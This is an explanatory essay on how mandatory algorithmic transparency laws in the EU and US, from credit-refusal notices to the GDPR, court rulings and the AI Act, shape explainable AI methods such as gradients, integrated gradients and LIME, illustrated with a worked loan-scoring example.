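# How Mandatory Algorithmic Transparency Rules Affect Explainable AI Research and Design

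## Public concern about opaque algorithms and the duties it produced

Algorithmic transparency rules are laws that impose transparency duties, which are obligations on organisations to disclose information about their automated systems or to explain the decisions those systems help make. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people, and organisations often turn to its methods when they have a transparency duty. But lawmakers wrote several of these duties without XAI in mind, so there can be a transparency gap between what the law means by transparency and what XAI methods supply.

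Calls for transparency are widespread in AI policy. A 2019 survey found that 73 of 84 AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023). The documents agree much less on who should be told what, and why.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Suppose a lender uses one to score loan applications. The applicant's details enter as numbers: income, debts, missed payments. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, for instance replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

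output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the fixed rule. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, until a last unit produces the score. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training procedure starts from random values, runs through past cases and repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts so that the errors shrink.

A loan officer can read the weights in a traditional credit scorecard. If each missed payment subtracts fifteen points, it does so for every applicant, and the officer can explain this in a letter. In a neural network, the same missed payment feeds many units at once, and its effect on the score depends on everything else in the application. Weights deep inside the network connect units that don't represent any named concept, so an engineer could print every weight and still not find the reason an application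 was refused.

A score may also depend on patterns that no developer intended. *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU law, cites a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training had led the system to associate the disease with metal tokens in images from particular hospitals.

Söderlund distinguishes this technical opacity from legal opacity, which arises when a company keeps a system confidential through trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. Even a simple decision tree is opaque to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret.

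Transparency, interpretability and explainability are different things, although writers often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is access to information about whether a system is in use, what data went into it and how it works. Interpretability is a property of the model itself: a person can follow how it reaches an output. Explainability is the capacity to give people an understandable account of an output, whether or not they could follow the model directly. A neural network whose owner publishes every weight is transparent in one sense but still not interpretable. A person could follow a scorecard's reasoning, but the scorecard isn't transparent if its owner keeps it secret.

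Developers can explain an opaque model by running a separate method on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Such an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what the model computed. The alternative is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Some models for predicting reoffending, for example, are short enough for a judge to memorise.

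### How alarm became law

The oldest duty still shaping explainable AI is the requirement that lenders give refused applicants specific reasons, in what is now called an adverse action notice. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the US Congress passed in 1974 in response to widespread credit discrimination. Neural networks were not part of the debate. O'Shaughnessy finds two aims in the record: applicants could correct errors or improve their credit, and, as the Senate reasoned in 1976, creditors who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate.

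They also played no part in the COMPAS affair, which did more than any other case to attach the phrase "black box" to algorithms in public life. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published *Machine Bias*. Its examples included Brisha Borden, who had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter. She did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, who had two armed robberies on his record, scored 3 and later committed grand theft. From data on about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the reporters concluded that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a wrongly high rating. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

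Two months later a defendant's challenge to the tool produced a duty of sorts. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge cited his high COMPAS scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he could not contest a score when Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), let the sentence stand. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report, the justices reasoned, and the judge had independent grounds. But they required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to carry written cautions:

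- the developer has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the tool weighs factors;
- nobody has yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population;
- some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool needs constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.

These cautions go to the judge. Loomis himself received no account of how his answers had become a score.

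Idaho went further in 2019 with House Bill 118, which opened all documents, data and records used to build a pretrial risk assessment tool to public inspection and barred developers from withholding them as trade secrets. The first draft also banned tools that were not "free from bias". O'Shaughnessy recounts that a computer scientist objected in committee that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would pay for the assessments. Without that clause, the bill passed almost unanimously. Legislators agreed on disclosure even though they could not agree that there was a problem. It was also unclear whether any Idaho county used an opaque commercial tool, and one county used a questionnaire with eight equally weighted questions.

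Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found no modern machine learning method in COMPAS. Northpointe condenses 137 questionnaire variables into subscales and, according to its documentation, computes a weighted sum of these, the defendant's age and age at first arrest. When Rudin and colleagues plotted the Broward County scores against age, the lower edge curved, although that formula should have produced a straight line. They estimated that each extra year lowered the raw general score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. Because ProPublica's regression had assumed a straight line, Rudin and colleagues argued that it could not support the claim that race raised the score. Researchers had argued for two years over a fairly simple sum because only Northpointe holds the formula, and for the same reason Rudin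 and colleagues could not confirm their own reconstruction.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" from 2013 to 2019 to select benefit applications for manual checks. Over the course of the scandal, they falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and demanded large repayments in a lump sum. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm and objected that it gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty called for a public register of government algorithms and for meaningful information to each affected person, even where a human makes the final decision.

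Members of parliament then asked to see the model. The state secretary replied in a letter of 26 November, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), that software does not turn into readable documents at the push of a button, and sent more than seventy related documents and a description. Staff had chosen the indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The software calculated thresholds and weights from thousands of applications that officials had already checked, and recalculated them as new cases came in. Each application received a score between 0 and 1, and the average score was 0.05.

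Parliament wanted to know how heavily each indicator had counted. The Ministerie van Financiën's follow-up *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, says this was impossible to state because the model weighed the indicators jointly and each could strengthen or weaken the others. People make the same complaint about neural networks, but the description would fit other methods equally well, such as large collections of decision trees, so it does not show that the model was a neural network.

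The model was only part of the scandal. Officials, not software, decided on the benefits, and they applied the law so strictly that a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the entire allowance. A readable model would have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but it would not have softened the repayment rules.

So the duties took shape largely around systems that somebody was keeping secret, and they may fit neural networks badly. If Idaho's rule had applied to Northpointe, Rudin and colleagues could have looked up the age term. A developer could meet the same rule by publishing a neural network's weights and training data, but a defendant would learn little from them. The lending rule rests on a similar assumption. One method suggested in its official commentary is to name the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below average, which is easy when each factor has its own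 score, but factors in a neural network generally don't.

### What people say they want

For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. Participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable (or, in some versions, understandable) even if it performed accurately, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). In the first study, 170 Americans rated twenty applications, and the median was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across all applications. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines or jobs.

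The researchers then asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, the average answer favored accuracy. High stakes and scarcity, the conditions under which people had most wanted explanations, moved the average slightly further toward accuracy.

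I would not give the slider results much weight, because hardly anyone wants a vaccine programme run by a system that is "not at all accurate", however well its decisions are explained.

The researchers suspect that their definition of accuracy exaggerated its appeal by stressing mistakes. Interpretability also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Rudin and colleagues cite work on several datasets, including Broward County's, in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black-box ones. Where there is no trade-off, the earlier ratings are the better guide to what people want.

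People who had longer to deliberate gave a more divided answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different mixes of accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios but valued explainability at least as much in the two others, partly because an explanation gives people a chance to learn and improve their prospects. The sample was small, but the jurors had days to think, and their reasoning is close to that of Congress on refused borrowers. Both studies predate the spread of chatbots from late 2022, so they record what people thought before most had used such a system.

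### Who receives the information, and for what purpose

O'Shaughnessy identifies five uses of transparency and explanation in policy and illustrates each with a case. The uses differ as much in who receives the information as in what it contains.

| Policy use | Case | Main recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific explanation requirements | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Affected person | Help applicants correct errors and improve their credit; deter discrimination |
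| Non-binding guidance on internal governance | US Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7 (2011) | The bank's own reviewers and managers | Let independent staff challenge a model |
| Governance rules in a highly regulated industry | Colorado SB21-169 on insurance (2021) | Regulator | Prevent unfair discrimination |
| Support for liability claims | Proposed EU AI Liability Directive (2022) | Claimant and court | Make fault and causation easier to prove |
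| Broad model and data disclosure | Idaho House Bill 118 (2019) | General public, in practice defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs | Open tools to outside challenge |

This scheme makes it easy to overlook the people who work with a system's output. Wisconsin's cautions are meant for one such person, the sentencing judge. The Dutch caseworkers had nothing comparable. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they knew neither the risk score of the file they were handling nor why the model had selected it.

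Every recipient of disclosed information has limits. Colorado's insurance regulator oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff, and O'Shaughnessy doubts that it could judge from technical explanations whether a practice discriminates unfairly. Outsiders cannot make that judgment instead, because the insurers' filings are confidential. Idaho relies entirely on outsiders to examine its pretrial tools. One national organisation has cited the state's law in a successful records request, but the Idaho groups O'Shaughnessy consulted had not kept up any active work devoted to these tools.

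Söderlund has more faith in authorities than in individuals. Söderlund's thesis is that the EU's main technology laws give individuals some transparency rights, but too few for them to secure trustworthy AI on their own, while oversight bodies get extensive access. Whether that access achieves anything depends on the oversight bodies' resources and their independence from political and industry pressure.

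For neural networks, how hard the duty is to meet also depends on who receives the information. A regulator can demand tests of outcomes, which don't require anyone to examine the network's weights. Colorado's early discussions centred on one such test, which infers applicants' likely race from their names and addresses and then looks for disparities. A refused applicant, however, gets a letter about a single decision, and the reasons it gives must be true of that decision.

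## What the laws require an explanation to contain

A bank that refuses a loan because of a neural network's score may owe the applicant an explanation under several laws, which differ on what the explanation must contain. Some require the reasons for the refusal, while others require an account of how the system works or how much its output affected the decision. The laws also differ on which decisions they cover, and a company can avoid some of them by keeping a human in the process.

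### The GDPR and the dispute over its wording

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

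Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) requires it to add "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the possible consequences of the processing. It normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same information about these decisions without waiting for a request.

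None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase comes from recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but create no rights by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could learn which inputs mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority lowered their chance of a loan.

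Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, partly on grounds of timing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people before any decision exists, so the information can only be general, and Article 15 uses the same words. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. On this reading, an applicant could find out how the system worked in general, but not why she was refused.

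Whether the law required a general description of the model or the reasons for a single refusal mattered a lot to anyone building a neural network. A general description is a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and a company can write it once. The reasons for a single refusal are a local explanation, and the company has to produce a new one for each person.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

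The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, first had to settle whether a credit score counts as a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it sent her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also pointed out that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

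If the judges had accepted that last argument, OQ would have been unable to get an explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but would not have counted as having made a decision, and the lender that made the decision would generally not know how the score was calculated.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effects, the German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with insufficient scores. The CJEU therefore held that calculating a score is itself the automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

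Having a loan officer sign the refusals therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The duty to explain also falls on the company that built the model, which is the one able to explain it. However, the judges did not define "strongly". In the case before them, a low score nearly always led to refusal, so a lender that often overrules its scores could still argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

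### What Dun & Bradstreet must tell a refused customer

The dispute between Goodman and Flaxman and their critics lasted until the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her actually showed very good credit standing.

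A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

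The CJEU judges confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. Their main reason was that Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand why the organisation reached it. They also relied on recital 71 but did not discuss the drafting history that Wachter and colleagues had stressed.

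The judges then ruled that an organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. They arrived at this wording by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish one for principles. They also compared translations of "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "important" in Polish, and concluded that the information must satisfy all of these senses.

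The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, and it must show people which of their data the system used. Sending someone a complex formula therefore does not meet the duty, and neither does describing every step of the process in detail. Publishing a neural network's weights would fail for the same reason. But the CJEU held that a model's complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

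For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. The judges didn't make counterfactuals compulsory, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether this kind of explanation would be enough in CK's case. Nor did they consider whether one counterfactual is enough when a model has thousands of inputs and many different changes would have reversed the outcome.

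The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the ruling. Dun & Bradstreet described one calculation, but the operator apparently acted on the result of another. If the Vienna court confirms this, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. An explanation therefore has to be faithful to the calculation used, which is hard to guarantee for a post-hoc explanation.

CK could not easily check this for herself. The Vienna court had worried that if people could not verify the information, any company could send false information and the right would be useless. The judges replied that people can already obtain their own data and check it for errors. They did not give CK the comparison scores on the expert's list, which would have involved other people's data.

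### When a company invokes trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people a right of access where access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because EU law requires weighing the two interests case by case, and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Under Recital 63, protecting secrets must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

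Under the CJEU's procedure, someone independent at least sees the material, whereas Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin. How well the procedure works depends on whether the independent reviewer can understand the material. The Vienna court needed an outside expert to work through what seems to have been a fairly ordinary scoring formula, and a neural network would be harder to understand.

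The procedure is also slow, and few people will pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian federal court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed her rights, but the company gave her nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court.

### The AI Act's duties to users and to affected persons

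The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI largely through product safety rules. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and decisions on public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that state each system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that this last requirement does not apply to a system without such capabilities, but would still have to show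 that deployers can interpret its output.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The Dutch benefits caseworkers would have fallen far short of these requirements. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account, but requires no particular one.

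Article 86 is the only provision of the EU AI Act that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline and applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

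In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) trace Article 86 of the AI Act to a late amendment by the European Parliament. The drafters wanted a wider rule than Article 22 of the GDPR, which many lawyers thought did not apply once a person had reviewed the case, even if that person merely followed the machine. The SCHUFA ruling then removed much of the need for one. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must still add something, because the legislature would not have passed a rule with no effect, and that it covers any use of a system that could by its nature materially influence the outcome. Their inference is reasonable, but recital 171 of the Act suggests a narrower scope, limited to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

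In the Dutch scandal, the model only selected files for officials to decide on, so under the narrow reading a parent might have no right to learn what part it played. The broad reading gives her a better argument, though a deployer could still reply that selecting a file does not influence what an official finds in it.

Article 86 is also unclear about how deep an explanation must go. A bank could say that the score was decisive and that the applicant's debts were the main element. The wording does not settle whether the bank must also explain why the model gave that score.

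### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in developing technical standards and the need for more guidance influenced the decision. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14, so neither article applies yet.

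As worded, the amended Article 113 makes the right to an explanation in Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. It keeps that date as the general starting date and does not list Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, among the exceptions.

It is much less certain that anyone can use the Article 86 right, because it depends on a system being "high-risk" and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could argue in response that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

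The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, the rule exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the date Chapter III applies, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. If that date is December 2027, the exemption covers every system in use today. Public authorities must still make their systems comply by August 2030.

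The exemption covers the whole regulation apart from its list of prohibited practices, so the literal reading favours the deployer. One could argue in response that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that answering a request for an explanation requires no redesign. The question remains unsettled. Article 86 formally applies, but a bank has good arguments for declining to act on it until at least December 2027.

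Even a willing deployer could have trouble complying. For sixteen months, it might owe people an explanation while its provider does not yet have to give it the information required by Article 13. The separate duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved also starts in December 2027, so until then many of those affected won't know they have anything to ask about.

### Pending changes to the GDPR and the new credit rules

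The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the same package, but they are not yet law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from the German IT security firm usd, says agreement on the remaining parts of the package is expected in the first half of 2027. Under the proposal, Article 22 would become a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful, and a company could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could also refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Article 15(1)(h) would keep its wording, but a lender might use the new ground to refuse an applicant who wants the information for a lawsuit.

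For loans, Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further than the GDPR. It applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, regardless of whether a human made the final decision or how strongly they relied on the score. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the outcome. A lender that rejects an application must say so without undue delay and disclose that it used automated processing.

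Member states had to apply their national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026. In countries that met that deadline, a refused borrower now has a right that does not depend on the meaning of "solely" or "strongly". Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will probably matter more for job applicants, students and benefit claimants than for borrowers.

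### Adverse action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to send the same adverse action notice whether a neural network or a branch manager refused the loan. The duty also covers closing an account or changing its terms for the worse, with some exceptions. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they may request them within 60 days.

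A lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

In one respect this requires less than the European rules, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. The lender must also list a factor even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. An applicant to a lender that uses a neural network could therefore receive an accurate list of four factors and still have little idea what to do about them.

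Well before SCHUFA, American law had also dealt with the problem of scores that lenders buy from other companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The agency that calculates the score supplies those factors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders not to use models too complex for them to give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts a credit limit because of how a customer spends money, giving "purchasing history" as the reason is probably too vague.

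The status of this guidance has been doubtful since May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance more sparingly. However, lenders would gain little from the end of the circulars, because the circulars interpreted an existing duty, and neither the statute nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

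Two states are about to require explanations for more than credit decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people beforehand what the technology is for and how it works, and in many cases let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic in plain language, in enough detail for the person to understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them, and must say how it used that output in the decision.

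California's threshold is the easiest to avoid. A business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses also don't have to disclose trade secrets, and California has no equivalent of the European procedure in which a court or authority sees the material. The underlying privacy act exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so much bank lending remains outside the rules.

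Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 uses a broader test. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must document the system's intended uses, training data and limitations for the companies that deploy it. Those companies must notify people when they interact with the system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe its role in plain language.

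Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports that the description of the software's part in a decision must come with a simple way to request more information about the system and its data, and an explanation of the rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for human review. The bill replaced a 2024 act that would have required the principal reasons for the decision but never took effect. A rejected job applicant in Colorado will now learn what part the software played, but perhaps not why it ranked her low. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on these disclosures, which may require more.

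Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### The properties required

None of these laws names a technical method for explaining a neural network. The closest they come is the CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data and the Regulation B commentary's arithmetic for picking reasons from a scorecard, and both are optional. The laws instead specify a set of properties, and companies and researchers have to find methods that have them.

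| Required property | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Plain and intelligible | GDPR; AI Act, Article 86; Consumer Credit Directive; California; Colorado |
| Specific to the person's own case | GDPR, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; AI Act, Article 86; Consumer Credit Directive; Regulation B; California |
| Faithful to what the system or lender actually did | GDPR ("actually applied"); Regulation B (factors actually considered) |
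| Limited to what matters most | AI Act, Article 86 ("main elements"); Regulation B (principal reasons); GDPR (concise, no account of every step) |
| Clear about the system's part in the decision | AI Act, Article 86; Consumer Credit Directive; California; Colorado |
| Usable for contesting the decision | GDPR; AI Act, recital 171 |
| Interpretable by the staff who use the system | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |

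## How an explanation is produced from a neural network

A lender that scores applications with a neural network can't find the reasons for a decision by reading the network's weights, so it has to compute them with a separate algorithm. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes local post-hoc explanations, which each explain one person's result, as the most prominent tool for this. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all produce a feature attribution, which is one number for each input feature. Counterfactual search produces a changed version of the application that would have succeeded.

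A network with a single unit is enough to show how each of them works. Its inputs are an applicant's income and debt, both in units of €10,000. Income has a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, and the unit replaces any negative total with zero:

f(income, debt) = max(0, income − debt)

The lender approves applications that score 1 or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 scores max(0, −1) = 0, so the lender refuses her. The reason is clear from the formula alone, so the reader can check every explanation below against it.

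### Gradients

The gradient is a list of slopes. For each input, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that input rises very slightly and the others stay the same:

∇f = (∂f/∂income, ∂f/∂debt)

Training a network already uses slopes of this kind, so calculating them for one applicant takes very little computing time. A positive slope means that a small increase in the input would raise the score.

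An applicant with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 4 scores 0.5 and is also refused. His slopes are +1 for income and −1 for debt, and the lender could name both as reasons. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, both slopes are zero. If her income rises to 3.1, the total inside the unit goes from −1 to −0.9, and the unit still outputs zero. The same happens if her debt falls to 3.9. The lender therefore has nothing to put in a notice, although income and debt are the model's only inputs. The zero slopes are correct, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and no tiny change would have helped her.

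In a large network some units are usually active, so slopes of exactly zero are rare. But the slopes can still be very small for someone far from approval, particularly if the network's last step converts the score into a probability.

Some variants calculate gradients at points around the applicant's exact position. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the applicant's data many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. If a quarter of the copies have more income than debt, the averages are +0.25 and −0.25. The analyst chooses the amount of noise, and with very little noise the averages return to zero.

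Integrated gradients compares the applicant with a second profile, called the baseline. The method averages the slope for each input along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. Suppose the baseline has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a score of 3. Along the line, the score falls steadily, reaches zero three-quarters of the way and stays there. The average slopes are therefore 0.75 for income and −0.75 for debt. Income changes by −2 and debt by +2, so each contributes −1.5 to the change in score. The lender can now report both income and debt as reasons, but these reasons depend on the analyst's choice of baseline.

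### LIME's local surrogate

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's weights or slopes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that returns a score. The algorithm makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. This simple model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

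Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the applicant and z is an altered copy. D measures the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. The term Ω penalises complicated surrogates. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features a surrogate could use.

A real run uses thousands of random copies, but four are enough for the loan. Move income and debt each up or down by 2. The copy with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 scores 3, and the other three score 0. All four are equally far from the applicant, so they count equally. The two copies with an income of 5 average 1.5 and the two with an income of 1 average 0, which gives a slope of 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The slope for debt is −0.375 by the same reasoning, and the surrogate is

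g = 0.75 + 0.375 × (income − 3) − 0.375 × (debt − 4).

The surrogate fits only roughly, giving the applicant 0.75 when her real score is 0 and missing each of the four copies by 0.75 too. With steps of 1 instead of 2, the slopes shrink to 0.25 and −0.25. With steps of 0.4, every copy scores zero and both slopes are zero, as they were in the gradient. The analyst's choice of neighbourhood therefore determines whether the method produces any explanation.

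Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user that estimate. This is generally sensible but wouldn't help here, because the flat surrogate from the smallest neighbourhood fits perfectly even though it contains no reasons.

The explanation also depends on which random copies are drawn. If none of them has more income than debt, the slopes are zero even in a wide neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME. A lender wanting to reproduce an explanation a year later would have to record the random numbers it used.

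The analyst also decides what the surrogate should imitate. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted it to the model's probabilities, although a straight line can go above 1 or below 0 and a probability cannot. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting it instead to the log odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability that it does not occur. Log odds can take any value, so a straight line suits them better, but the coefficients then describe a quantity less directly related to the decision.

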